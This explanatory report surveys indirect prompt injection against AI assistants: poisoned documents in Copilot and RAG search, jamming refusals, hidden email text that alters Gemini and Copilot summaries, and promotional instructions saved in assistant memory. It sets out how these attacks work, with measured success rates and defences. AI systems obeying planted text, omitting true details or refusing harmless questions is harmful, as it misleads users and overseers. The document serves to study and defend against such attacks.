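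Limiting the damage works less well for a slanted summary than for a stolen file, because the software can forbid the actions needed to steal a file but has to let the model write answers. It is also unclear whether Microsoft's rule would count a false summary as a vulnerability.

Checking the answers with a second model has drawbacks. Greshake and colleagues thought that a supervising model might recognise a scam from the answer alone, but to recognise a false summary it would have to read the source, which would expose it to the planted text. A simpler model that had never been trained to follow instructions would be a safer checker, but it might miss a disguised injection.

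Bing Chat no longer exists in the form the researchers tested. Microsoft renamed it Microsoft Copilot in November 2023 (Microsoft, 2023), and in October 2026 the company was moving users of the Edge sidebar to another new version, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft pushed Copilot hard in Edge*. Edge also now has an agent that can carry out tasks on websites. According to Microsoft's *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025), the agent treats page content as untrusted and asks the user before continuing on a site that seems unrelated to the task. The 2023 results therefore don't show how often today's Copilot would follow the same injected instructions.

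Attacks like those the researchers predicted have since appeared in real use. Microsoft (2026) found attempts to plant product recommendations in assistants' memory, which combine the advertising of the camera test with the persistence that the researchers had shown on a mock application. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) found planted instructions on public websites, including some meant to disrupt AI systems and roughly 1,500 meant to manipulate reputations. They also found about 4,000 meant to protect a site's data and 3,000 meant to identify AI bots. According to SecurityWeek, a similar search described in Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) found pranks and attempts to keep AI agents away. In the 2023 list of threats, the person planting the text was an attacker and the assistant's user was the victim. The list did not include website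 owners who wanted AI systems to leave them alone.

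## Company document search that answers wrongly or not at all

Many companies give employees an assistant that answers questions from the company's own files. One example is Copilot for Microsoft 365, which is separate from the web chatbot that Greshake and colleagues tested. Many people write these files, and an employee who asks a question seldom knows who wrote the passages used in the answer. In 2024, two groups of researchers showed that a single planted document could make such a system present false figures as the only ones, or refuse to answer.

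### How the system finds its passages

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each document into passages. An embedding model, a program trained to compare meanings, then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The stored vectors form the index.

When an employee asks a question, the embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the software compares it with the passages in the index. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

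sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the question's vector and d is the passage's. A score near 1 means the two vectors point in almost the same direction, so the passage is probably about the subject of the question. The system adds the highest-scoring passages, often five, to the context, and the model answers from them. Copilot also runs a compliance check on the answer and usually links to its source documents.

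The score measures only how closely a passage resembles the question, so a passage can score just as high if it is false or contains an instruction.

Many people can add text to the index, which is the permission that matters for injection. Mandy (2024), in *ConfusedPilot*, an article for the security company Symmetry Systems, points out that anyone who can save a file where the assistant will index it can plant text, and that this may include external partners. The index can also contain text that no employee wrote, such as a supplier's product sheet or a customer's complaint. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, identify reviews, network logs and web pages as other sources, and note that the person planting the text may be unable to see any of the other documents. They suggest that an employee might plant text to keep customers' complaints out of the answers,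 and that a business owner might do it to keep bad reviews out of AI-written summaries.

### One planted report in Copilot

*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested Copilot for Microsoft 365 on the files of an invented company. A regional manager's genuine report showed that fleece jacket sales were rising and recommended expanding. A saleswoman with no part in the decision wrote a false report saying that sales were falling and the company would close its operations in the region. She shared it with the manager and with the executive who would decide. The executive then asked Copilot about jacket sales.

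The attack failed when the false report contained only false figures. Copilot described both reports and linked to each, so the executive could see that they conflicted and find out who had written them.

The researchers then added a short instruction to the false report. Copilot presented only that report, no matter where in the document the instruction appeared. Another instruction removed the citation, so the executive had no link to follow. In another version, the researchers added text that triggered one of Copilot's safeguards, and Copilot refused to discuss jacket sales, even though the genuine report was still in place and the executive was still allowed to read it.

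Suppressing the genuine report was an integrity harm and the refusal was an availability harm, although both were only demonstrations. The failed first attempt makes the study more convincing because it contained the same false figures as the successful one, so the instruction is probably why the genuine report disappeared.

Security engineers call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which a program with broad permissions misuses them on behalf of someone with fewer. The saleswoman could not edit or delete the manager's report, but she could get Copilot to leave it out. Removing the citation also did harm, because, as RoyChowdhury and colleagues point out, an executive who distrusts every answer without a source avoids the false figures but loses much of the use of the assistant.

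The paper gives no success rates. The researchers repeated the same question and recorded how long the answer took to change, which shows that the effect occurred but not how reliably. The printed answers also combine the false report's percentage declines with the genuine report's revenue figures. The paper doesn't explain why, and it could be Copilot's error or a mistake in preparing the examples.

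The false report took effect only after Copilot had indexed it. With one planted document among 100 genuine ones on the subject, Copilot began to leave out the genuine information after 74 seconds. With 50 planted among 500, this took 406 seconds. The refusals took longer to appear, between 284 and 712 seconds when the researchers planted only the text that caused them.

The index also lagged when the saleswoman deleted her report. Copilot kept using the false information for about 42 seconds after she deleted the document, or about 74 seconds if she removed only the false text and kept the document. During that time, an answer could link to a file that no longer existed. Mandy lists this persistence among the study's key findings, though it was brief. The document that RoyChowdhury and colleagues print for this test contains false figures but no instruction, so by itself it shows an outdated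 index rather than prompt injection. They also report combining the deletion with the injected version.

A false answer can last much longer if somebody copies it. If a trusted executive pastes Copilot's false figures into a memo in good faith, Copilot can index that memo and cite it to others, even after the original report is deleted. RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe this risk but do not measure how often it would happen.

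### Microsoft's response and the question of who may write

The Stack asked Microsoft for comment, but its article, *Microsoft's RAG Copilot can be tricked into leaking enterprise secrets, researchers claim*, includes no reply. According to Mandy, Microsoft contacted the researchers after they presented the work at DEF CON, a hacker conference. Neither account mentions a fix. Symmetry Systems, whose chief executive, Mohit Tiwari, supervised the research, sells data-security tools and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

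The researchers' project page, *ConfusedPilot*, reports the same problem in RAG systems built on other models, not just in Microsoft's product, and attributes it mostly to poor access control. David Sancho of the security company Trend Micro similarly told The Stack that such a system works better with a closed store of documents, where employees cannot freely add instructions for the model.

A closed store would have stopped the saleswoman, but it would also have defeated much of the assistant's purpose, which is to find what colleagues have written. A company can decide this by subject. It could let the assistant answer questions about pay or safety procedures only from documents that a named team maintains, and leave the rest of the index open.

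The other obvious remedy, having the model ignore instructions in documents, would interfere with some legitimate requests. In an example from RoyChowdhury and colleagues, an employee asks the model to summarize last season's sales by following the company's tutorial on writing summaries. The employee wants the model to follow the tutorial's instructions, so the model would have to distinguish instructions the user has chosen from those that merely came with a retrieved passage.

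### Jamming an answer with a plain instruction

Shafran and colleagues measured how often refusals occurred under an attack they call jamming, in which someone plants a document to stop the system from answering a particular question. They tried three ways of writing the document. One used a plain instruction, which is the only simple injection of the three, and the others used a second language model or an automated search.

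The researchers built their own RAG systems from two public collections, one with 2.6 million Wikipedia documents and the other with 8.8 million web documents. They took 100 questions from each and added one planted document per question. The model usually received five passages, so at least four were genuine. A separate model judged whether each reply answered the question. They counted a question as jammed only if the system had answered it before they planted the document and failed to answer it afterwards.

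Shafran and colleagues planted an instruction for the model to give a particular excuse. The table shows the percentage of questions jammed for two of the three excuses, with one of the two embedding models they tested.

| Model | Wikipedia: lack of information | Wikipedia: safety | Web documents: lack of information | Web documents: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 87% | 80% | 75% | 55% |
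| Llama-2-13B | 87% | 61% | 79% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 47% | 56% | 40% |
| Vicuna-7B | 77% | 82% | 68% | 65% |
| Vicuna-13B | 86% | 50% | 71% | 36% |
| Mistral-7B | 82% | 21% | 68% | 16% |

With the other embedding model, the rates for web documents were lower, between 31% and 55% when the excuse was a lack of information.

That excuse usually worked best, perhaps because the system prompt already told the model to reply "I don't know" if it could not answer. The injected instruction therefore asked for a reply the operator had approved in other circumstances. The operator's rule is still worth having because it stops the model from making up answers.

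These models are old and small, and their scores do not describe the products companies use now. The researchers also ran the experiment as a demonstration on their own systems.

### Why a refusal is hard to check

An employee can check a wrong answer by comparing its claim with a document or another source. A refusal is harder to check because it contains no claim about the subject. "I don't have enough information" is a statement about the index, and to test it the employee would have to do the assistant's job and search the index by hand.

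Refusals are also common without any attack. In *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025), a study of planted text and guardrails, 13% of the questions in two standard collections and 43% in a third went unanswered before the researchers planted any text. Shafran and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to say where the television series *Sex and the City* takes place, because the question set off a filter for sexual content. An employee used to such refusals has little reason to suspect that a colleague caused the next one.

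An operator is better placed to investigate a refusal, but will do so only if somebody reports it. The operator can see which passages the system retrieved, remove them one at a time and ask the question again. If the system answers when one passage is missing, that passage is worth examining.

A vague answer may attract even less attention. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) studied planted documents that lead a model to discuss the subject fluently without committing to an answer. They argue that users will blame gaps in the company's documents, which would delay discovery of the cause. This is plausible, but they did not test it on users.

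Their most effective documents came from an automated process and produced vague answers to 80–98% of questions across three models and three collections. The results of prompt injection, which they tried for comparison, varied much more. With Mistral-7B, it produced vague answers to 89% of financial questions, but with Llama-2-7B, it did so for only 16% of questions that required combining several facts. In the Llama test, 79% of replies were so uninformative that the researchers classed them as outright failures, which are easier to spot than vague answers.

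### Safety scores and jamming

Shafran and colleagues compared their results with DecodingTrust, a set of tests that scores models on matters such as toxic language, privacy and robustness. Of the three models with seven billion parameters, DecodingTrust rated Llama-2-7B the most trustworthy overall and the least toxic, but Shafran and colleagues found it the easiest to jam.

Shafran and colleagues argue that safety scores partly measure a model's reluctance to produce anything harmful, and that jamming exploits this reluctance. A model that readily refuses dangerous requests may need only a weak hint of danger to refuse a harmless one. If so, a company that chooses its model by safety score could end up with a search system that is easier to jam. They propose measuring resistance to jamming as a safety property in its own right.

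The evidence for the correlation is weak. It comes from only three models, one of which DecodingTrust tested in a modified version. Other safety benchmarks ranked the models differently, and some showed no relation to jamming. The plain-instruction results fit the explanation only partly, since the safety excuse worked slightly more often on Vicuna-7B than on Llama-2-7B. Reluctance to cause harm also does not explain why the excuse of lacking information usually worked better.

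### Guardrails set off by someone else's text

Planted text can prevent an answer either by instructing the model to refuse or by triggering a guardrail. If a guardrail checks the retrieved passages along with the question, something in a passage can make the whole exchange look dangerous or confidential, and the guardrail then blocks the answer to an innocent question. RoyChowdhury and colleagues believe that in the Copilot test, the model treated everything it had retrieved as confidential, including the genuine report.

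The guardrail is working as its designers intended, but it blocks an employee who did nothing to set it off. Rewording the question may not help if the search returns the same passage. The refusal may also suggest that the employee asked for something improper, which could discourage them from reporting the refusal.

*Hoist with His Own Petard* tested this kind of denial on eight models. In one set of results, the attack blocked answers to 79% of questions with GPT-4, and the rates for all the models ranged from 65% with Vicuna-33B to 97% with Llama-2-7B. The researchers planted fewer texts than there were questions, so some texts blocked several answers. These models are now out of date.

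Separate guardrail programs have a similar weakness. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, found text that made Llama Guard 3, a filter from Meta, block more than 97% of legitimate requests. They had access to the filter's internal workings, and they placed the text in a template on the user's side rather than in a searchable document. Their result shows how high a filter's false alarm rate can get under conditions that favour the attacker, not how much disruption a simple planted document would cause.

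Retrieved text can also make a guardrail miss harmful content. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) reports that adding documents to users' queries changed guardrails' verdicts in 3% to 24% of cases, depending on the guardrail. On average, 72% of those changes made the verdict worse, mostly because the guardrail missed harmful content it had previously caught. An operator who makes the guardrail less sensitive to reduce false alarms may make these misses more frequent.

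### Later tests of the plain instruction

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, repeated the plain-instruction attack with a newer model, GPT-4o-mini. They used 100 questions for each of five standard collections, and the attack still succeeded on 68% to 100% of them.

They then added more documents containing the correct answers to each collection and repeated the test. The attack's success rate fell to between 0% and 3%. In the original Wikipedia collection, a search usually found only one passage with the correct answer, which left room among the top five results for planted text. After the additions, several correct passages competed for those places. When a planted passage did get through, the model also had more correct passages to draw on.

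This suggests that a subject covered by dozens of consistent documents is harder to jam than one that appears in a single memo. People often need the search system to find that kind of memo.

On the Wikipedia questions, two defences that change how the system uses retrieved passages cut the attack's success rate from 85% to 7% and 8%, and a third that also filters the passages cut it to 1%. Filters for unnatural text made no difference, probably because a plain instruction reads like ordinary writing. All ten models in a wider comparison were vulnerable to planted documents, although Claude was much more resistant than the rest.

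Shafran and colleagues had already found that training could help. They tested SecAlign, which trains a model to ignore instructions in the material it is given. When the injected excuse was a lack of information, jamming fell from 45–70% to 0–5% on three models. The test used only 20 questions, and the researchers warned that the training might also lead a model to ignore legitimate instructions.

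### Whether the search finds the planted text

Many of these results favour the attacker by assuming the question is known in advance. Shafran and colleagues prepared a document to match the exact question, and the search returned it more than 97% of the time. In a real company, the person planting the text has to guess what coworkers will ask, and the document has to rank above everything else on the subject.

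Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested this objection in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, using 11 public collections of about 26,000 to 8.8 million documents each. In each collection, they planted one text for each of 100 questions and checked whether it appeared in the top five results. An ordinary injected instruction never appeared there. The objection is therefore correct for the simplest case, in which someone adds a general command to a large collection and hopes the search will find it.

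When the researchers used an automated process to fit the text to a question, the search returned that text nearly every time in most collections. The process was cheap and needed no access to the embedding model's internals. But this is no longer simple injection, and it depended on knowing or guessing which embedding model the company used, because a text fitted to one model often did much worse with another.

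The outcome depended on how closely the genuine documents matched the question, which agrees with the result Zhang, Xin and colleagues obtained by adding correct documents. The number of documents in a collection made no visible difference, and larger and newer embedding models gave no clear protection.

The test is less informative about insiders. The ordinary text that Chang and colleagues planted was a command unrelated to the subject of the question, so a search based on meaning would not be expected to return it. In the Copilot study, the executive asked about jacket sales, the subject of the saleswoman's report. She did not need to tailor her text to the search, because a false document on the right subject is already relevant. An outsider who knows the subject, such as a supplier writing about its own products, has some of the same advantage.

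A planted document can also turn up for questions whose exact wording the attacker did not foresee. When Shafran and colleagues reworded their questions, the search still returned documents prepared for the original wording about 60% to 80% of the time in nearly every test. But these documents, which came from their automated method, jammed far fewer of the reworded questions.

### A worked estimate of the risk

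The four conditions for harm can be turned into a monthly estimate for one planted document:

harmful answers = queries × P(retrieved) × P(obeyed) × P(unnoticed)

P(obeyed) here accounts for any guardrail the injection must get past. Suppose employees ask 10,000 questions a month and a supplier has planted a document to hide its record of late deliveries. All the numbers below are invented.

| Invented case | Queries a month | Retrieved | Obeyed | Unnoticed | Harmful answers a month |
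|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted document in an open index | 10,000 | 0.5% | 60% | 70% | 21 |
| Many genuine documents on the same subject | 10,000 | 0.05% | 60% | 70% | 2.1 |
| Model trained to ignore such instructions | 10,000 | 0.5% | 5% | 70% | 1.75 |
| Employees check sources more often | 10,000 | 0.5% | 60% | 35% | 10.5 |

In the first case, the search returns the planted document for 50 questions, the model obeys it in 30 of them, and employees accept 21 of the altered answers. Those 21 are 0.21% of all questions, so a company that checked a random sample of 100 answers would probably find none of them. But if employees asked 60 questions about the supplier that month, more than a third of the answers misled them. The error rate can therefore be low across the whole system but high on the subject the attacker cares about.

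For a refusal, the last probability is the chance that the employee gives up instead of finding the document another way, because they can see that there is no answer. If 40% give up, the same 30 obeyed instructions leave 12 questions unanswered.

The four numbers are also less independent than the formula implies. An instruction that removes the citation makes the answer harder to check, but the missing citation may also make a careful employee suspicious. An employee who has seen one strange answer may then check many later ones.

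The published experiments cover the second and third factors. Their results range from almost never to almost always, depending on the collection, the model and the defences. None measured the last factor with employees doing their own work. A company could measure it by planting harmless false statements in a test index, asking volunteers to use the search for ordinary tasks, and counting how many false answers they question.

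## Email summaries altered by the sender

Anyone with an employee's email address can put text in that employee's inbox, whereas adding a document to a company's search index requires permission to save a file there. Email programs now offer AI summaries of messages, so a stranger can write text that the recipient's assistant will read and summarize. In 2025 and 2026, researchers used such text to put false security warnings, amounts and dates into summaries. In October 2026, the email-security company Barracuda described phishing emails (fraudulent messages that usually seek a password or a payment) written for both the recipient and the recipient's assistant. None of this work identifies a victim of an altered summary.

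### What the assistant reads

An email can contain text that its recipient doesn't see, because the mail program does not display everything in the message's underlying code. A summariser that works from that code may pass the hidden text to the model. Arntz (2026) points out in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* that this depends on how the tool prepares the message. The same email can therefore alter the summary in one program and have no effect in another.

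Scott Miserendino, chief technology officer of DataBee, told ReversingLabs that the email system delivers the text to the model automatically. A planted document enters the model's context only if it is selected over other passages, but an email doesn't have to be selected this way when the user asks for a summary of it.

The summary then appears in Google's or Microsoft's own panel, where the sender's words can look like the product's. Apollo Raines, who develops an AI tool for reviewing code, told Arntz that people have learned to distrust emails but not their assistants. *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Andi Ahmeti of the security company Permiso was struck by how much more convincing injected text became inside the assistant's panel. Both remarks are impressions rather than measurements.

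### False warnings in Gemini and Copilot

On 4 February 2025, a researcher using the name blurrylogic reported a flaw in the email summaries that Google's Gemini model writes for Google Workspace, the company's office software. The researcher sent the report to 0DIN, a programme that Mozilla founded to reward people who find flaws in AI products, and 0DIN published it on 10 July.

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes a demonstration in which the recipient opened an email and asked Gemini to summarise it. Gemini added a warning that the recipient's Gmail password had been compromised and gave a phone number to call. The warning came from hidden text in the email but seemed to come from Google. The email needed no link or attachment, so a filter that inspects only those would not detect it. Figueroa notes that a criminal could send such emails in bulk, but each victim would still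 have to request a summary and act on it.

0DIN's *Google Gemini G-Suite Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) rates the flaw as medium severity and describes a user asking for a summary of all their unread mail. The false warning could then reach someone who had never opened the email.

A journalist at Information Age repeated the test and got Gemini to display a link instead of a telephone number, according to Startup Daily's *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing as pretend AI*. The false text also appeared in the summaries that Gemini writes automatically for long email threads, so users did not always have to ask for a summary.

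These were all demonstrations. Google said it had seen no evidence of anyone using the method in an attack, as SC Media also reported. Google runs the mail service, so it is well placed to search for such messages, but neither report explains how it searched. Someone who gave away a password over the phone might also never connect the call with an email summary.

Google said that it trains its models to resist malicious instructions, removes suspicious links from summaries and asks for confirmation before some actions, according to Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025). Removing links would help against the journalist's version of the attack, but the original attack used a telephone number. Figueroa recommended removing invisible text before the model reads the email, and checking summaries for telephone numbers, web addresses and urgent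 security language.

Microsoft's Copilot had a similar weakness. In early 2026, Permiso tested three ways to summarise an email with Copilot: a button in Outlook, a chat pane beside the message and Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* reports that the Outlook button refused to summarise a short email with an obvious injection. When the researchers made the email longer and more natural, the button sometimes gave a normal summary and sometimes included traces of the injected text. The chat pane was usually more cautious, though it followed the injected instructions in some email programs. Copilot in Teams was the most likely to add the attacker's text to the end of a normal summary.

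The researchers used this to add a false alert about an unrecognised sign-in, with a link for securing the account. They gave no success rates, so the ranking of the three is only a rough guide. It does show that results from testing "Copilot" in one window may not apply in another, and users have no reason to expect a difference.

Permiso reported the problem to Microsoft on 23 January 2026. Microsoft reproduced it within five days, finished releasing its fixes on 11 March and listed the flaw publicly the next day. Permiso mentions no attack on a real user.

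### True details left out

A summary can also mislead by leaving something out. In August 2026, the security company Forcepoint published a test in which hidden text replaced an email's true details with false ones. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes the summariser, which Forcepoint built for Outlook using Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and tested with invented data. The software joined the email's headers and body into one text. The system prompt contained only a statement that the model was an email summariser and an instruction to summarise what the user provided.

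Gibney wrote two versions of an email about an invoice. They looked almost identical in Outlook, but one contained a hidden passage that gave a different amount and date and an instruction to rely on them. In that version, the recipient saw 537 characters, while the model received 1,009. Gibney decided in advance what would count as success and ran each version ten times.

All ten summaries of the clean email gave the true deadline, 21 August 2026, and named the person mentioned in the message. All ten summaries of the altered email omitted the name and gave 3 September, nearly two weeks later, instead of the true deadline. They also gave the amount as €46,200, more than five times the real figure. None mentioned the hidden passage or any conflict between the two sets of details.

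ReversingLabs reports Gibney as saying that the attack succeeds reliably "in production conditions", but his article does not support this. It describes a summariser with no guardrails, which Gibney calls the most vulnerable way to build one. He tested one message on one model, with the randomness of the model's output set to its minimum. The ten runs were therefore close to one run repeated, and their ten successes are weak evidence of how often the injection would work at ordinary settings.

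Gibney also acknowledges that he did not test the hidden text and the instruction separately. Without the instruction, the false details might have produced a summary that gave both amounts. When RoyChowdhury and colleagues left out their instruction, Copilot described both sales reports. The instruction is therefore the more likely cause of the omissions, though the two systems were different.

Gibney's summariser left out a deadline and a name. Neither his test nor the work on Gemini and Copilot made a summary leave out a real security warning, such as a bank's fraud alert. Suppressing one would usually be harder for an attacker, because the warning would be in someone else's email and the assistant would have to read both messages together.

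A defence could have the same effect by accident. Genuine fraud alerts often contain a telephone number and urgent language, so a filter that removed these from summaries would remove some true warnings. Google now tells administrators that Gemini leaves any message with malicious prompts out of a summary and notifies the user that it has excluded some content. If Gemini misjudged a genuine message, the notice would at least give the user a reason to check the inbox.

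The same protection can turn an integrity attack into a small availability harm. Google tells users that Gemini may not respond at all when one of the messages it was asked to summarise is malicious. The user can still read the messages, but one stranger's email could stop them getting a summary of everyone else's, much as a planted document can block an answer about jacket sales.

### Malicious messages described as harmless

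*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes Barracuda's October 2026 findings on a real phishing campaign that combined an ordinary lure with a hidden prompt injection. The email looked like internal correspondence and included a locked attachment and its password. Opening the attachment would lead to stolen login details or malicious software. If the recipient ignored the email, the hidden text could make an AI assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent when summarising the inbox.

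The email came from a public-sector domain and had a trusted spam score, which helped it pass filters based on sender reputation. The attachment was password-protected, which made it difficult for security software to inspect.

In another of Barracuda's examples, an invoice contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false priority task telling the employee to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who did so could send the company's money to the attacker. This resembles the false warnings in Gemini and Copilot, but it looks like routine office work rather than an alarm.

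Barracuda's findings are evidence of attempts, but neither Mascellino nor Arntz reports that an assistant obeyed the text or that anyone lost money. The company did not say how widespread the campaign was. It sells protection against such emails, so it has a commercial interest in the threat. Its earlier *Threat Spotlight* (2025) also reported malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails.

Proofpoint, another email-security company, found a phishing email that posed as a notice about a Gmail password, according to TechInformed. Its hidden instructions targeted AI security tools, not summarisers. Getting past a security tool can do more damage than altering a summary, because the tool may decide whether the message reaches the inbox, and even employees who never use summaries are exposed.

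An assistant can also call a phishing email harmless without any injection. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) found that the same model could detect nearly all phishing emails or miss nearly all of them, depending on its system prompt. The best prompts told the model to look for particular signs, especially a link whose domain differed from the sender's. When attackers registered a domain that matched their link, detections under these prompts fell by up to half. A summary that calls a malicious email safe therefore doesn't by itself show that hidden text influenced the assistant.

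### Whether this is ordinary phishing

False password alerts and changed payment details are old scams, and the victim still has to make the call, follow the link or send the money. Hidden text is not new either. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) reports that Barracuda identified more than a million phishing emails that used hidden, harmless text to mislead mail filters. On this view, the assistant is just another channel for existing scams.

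Security specialists who take prompt injection seriously also say that real attacks are rare. Steve Wilson, co-chair of OWASP's generative AI security project, told ReversingLabs that he had seen no evidence of a "routine, large-scale email attack technique yet". Proofpoint found tools for producing such emails on sale to criminals, but its researcher Yaniv Miron said that most reports still came from research and speculation, according to CMOtech Asia. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (May 2026) put the number of documented prompt injection victims at no more than a handful. Both companies sell email protection, so they had little to gain from playing down the threat.

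The fraud itself is comparable to ordinary phishing, but the assistant changes how it reaches its target. The assistant can bring back an email that the recipient had sensibly ignored and present it as a task. The visible message can be innocuous, so looking for odd links or clumsy wording does not help. A summary can also give false details of an email whose visible text is accurate, as in Forcepoint's test. Ordinary phishing has no equivalent, because the recipient reads the email itself.

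It is plausible that people trust a message more when the assistant relays it, but this is harder to judge. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* cites a study of 12,511 employees by Rozema and Davis, in which anti-phishing training did not significantly reduce how often they clicked on phishing links. If many employees already trust phishing emails, an assistant has less suspicion to overcome than Raines suggests. An experiment could settle this by showing one group a false alert in an email and another the same alert in a summary, then comparing how many people act on it.

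### What mail filters still catch

The filters that screen all email can block one with an injection if it has a known malicious link, a dangerous attachment or a sender with a bad reputation. They are less useful against a message like the one in the Gemini demonstration, which has no link or attachment and could come from an account in good standing.

Wilson argues that filters should look for hidden text. He told ReversingLabs that it is hard for software to decide whether a sentence is a malicious instruction, but easier to detect that an email contains a lot of text its recipient cannot see. But hidden text helped the million emails that Barracuda found get past filters, which may have read the hidden words without checking whether a person could see them. Legitimate newsletters also contain some hidden text, so a filter that blocked every email containing it would block wanted mail.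 Removing the hidden text before the model reads the message avoids this problem, because the recipient still gets the email.

In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced a filter for prompt injection in Defender for Office 365, its email-security product. The filter treats a detected injection as high-confidence phishing and quarantines the email before an assistant can process it. It is on by default, but only for customers with the more expensive licences. Microsoft later postponed the general release from September to early October.

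According to the announcement, the filter identifies attacks meant to extract information, discover an assistant's tools or expose its system prompt. The announcement does not mention false summaries, so it is unclear how well the filter would catch an email that only changed an amount or a date in the summary. Microsoft also always keeps high-confidence phishing out of the inbox, so a genuine email that the filter misjudged would go unseen until somebody checked the quarantine.

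*Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (Office 365 IT Pros, 2026) identifies shared mailboxes as a gap in the filter's coverage. Copilot can read any shared mailbox the user has access to, such as one for customer enquiries, and these often receive mail from strangers. The article concludes that companies should license such mailboxes for the filter separately.

Microsoft also lets companies stop Copilot from using external email in its answers. According to Office 365 IT Pros, this works without the more expensive licence and covers messages that arrived before the company turned it on. It protects against strangers better than a filter does, because it does not depend on recognising an injection. But it prevents Copilot from using mail from customers and suppliers, and it would not stop an injection sent from a colleague's account.

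These measures work alongside Microsoft's attempts to make the model distinguish outside text from instructions. Barracuda recommends that a person also approve every payment and change to a supplier's details. That check works only if the person approving the change confirms it with the supplier through a known contact, since rereading the same summary would repeat the error.

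## Promotional instructions saved in assistants' memory

An injection in an email usually affects only the answers an assistant writes while the email is in its context. But if the injected text gets the assistant to save something in its memory, the effect can last for weeks and spread to unrelated conversations. On 10 February 2026, Microsoft reported that 31 companies had tried to promote themselves through assistants' memory, using links that offered to summarise a web page. Microsoft calls the practice AI recommendation poisoning.

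### How one saved sentence reaches many answers

A model does not remember users between conversations, so the software around it saves facts about them, such as that a user is vegetarian, and adds them to the context when the user later asks for a recipe. Products differ in how they do this. After reading an investigation by Johann Rehberger, Willison concluded that ChatGPT added a detailed summary of a user's old conversations to the system prompt. He had first guessed that it searched them for relevant passages. He once had to repeat an experiment because ChatGPT had access to earlier chats that showed he was in Half Moon Bay, and he complained that memory adds conditions that can "invisibly affect the output".

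ChatGPT now relies less on users asking it to remember things. On 4 June 2026, OpenAI began giving paying users in the United States a new version of "dreaming", a process that builds memories in the background from past chats, according to the technology site Thurrott. OpenAI says this makes it easier to include details that come up naturally in conversation. Users may also be less aware of what ChatGPT has saved, since they may never have asked it to save anything.

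*MEMORY Wins All* (2026), a study of bias planted through social media posts, explains that an assistant receives its memory as trusted context, so a planted entry can influence every request that recalls it for as long as the entry exists. In the vendors' ranking that Damianakis and Psounis compiled, automatically stored memories have no authority. But memory is useful only if the assistant acts on it. For example, a user who has mentioned a nut allergy wants every recipe to take it into account.

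The effect of one click can be written as a product:

altered answers per click = P(saved) × n × P(used)

Here n is the number of relevant questions the user asks while the entry is in memory, and P(used) is the chance that the entry changes any one answer. To use invented numbers, if 30% of clicks lead to a saved entry, the user later asks 20 relevant questions, and the entry changes 10% of the answers, then each click produces 0.3 × 20 × 0.1, or 0.6, altered answers on average. An instruction on a web page that the assistant read for only one question, with the same 10% chance of working, would produce 0.1. The attempt can fail at the extra step of saving the entry, but once the entry is saved, the text doesn't have to reach the assistant again.

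### Fifty prompts from 31 companies

Microsoft's researchers reviewed 60 days of email traffic for links to AI assistants. They found 50 distinct prompts intended to save a promotional message in an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health, legal services, software and food.

Every case involved a real business rather than hackers or scammers. One of the companies sold security products. Most of the examples Microsoft printed presented a website as a trusted or expert source on some subject. The most aggressive prompts contained full marketing copy with product features and selling points. Several prompts promoted sites that gave health advice or sold financial services, and one promoted a web address that people could easily confuse with a well-known site's.

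The companies needed no technical skill. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including website plugins, whose makers advertised them as a way to build a presence in AI memory.

Microsoft reports 31 companies in both its introduction and its findings, so the figure of 50 companies in some secondary reports is wrong. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, refers to "over 50 companies" in a summary labeled as AI-generated. The figure appears to be a count of prompts, which Microsoft gives as "over 50" in its introduction and 50 in its findings. Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* reports the numbers correctly.

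Neither number shows how common the practice is. Microsoft doesn't say how many emails contained the links, how many links it reviewed in total or how many people clicked. Its sample would also have missed buttons that appeared only on websites. Thirty-one is therefore the minimum number of companies involved.

### From a click to a recommendation

When a reader clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's web page, the link opens the reader's own assistant with a prompt already filled in to summarize the page and remember the company favourably. The reader gets the summary and has no reason to suspect anything else happened. If the assistant saves the favourable remark, the software may add it to the context weeks later, when the reader asks for advice on the same subject. The assistant may then recommend the company as though the reader preferred it.

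This is indirect injection, because the company wrote the instruction and the reader did not intend it. Unlike text planted in an email or document, the company's words arrive as the user's own message, which has more authority than a retrieved page. Marking outside text, one of the defences Microsoft uses, does not help if the software treats the whole prompt as the user's. But the software can tell that a prompt came from a link, so an assistant could refuse to save anything from such a prompt until the user confirmed it.

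Microsoft demonstrated part of this sequence with an invented website. After someone clicked the site's summary button, the assistant's saved memories listed the site as a trusted source. Microsoft did not publish a test of whether the saved entry then changed the assistant's recommendations.

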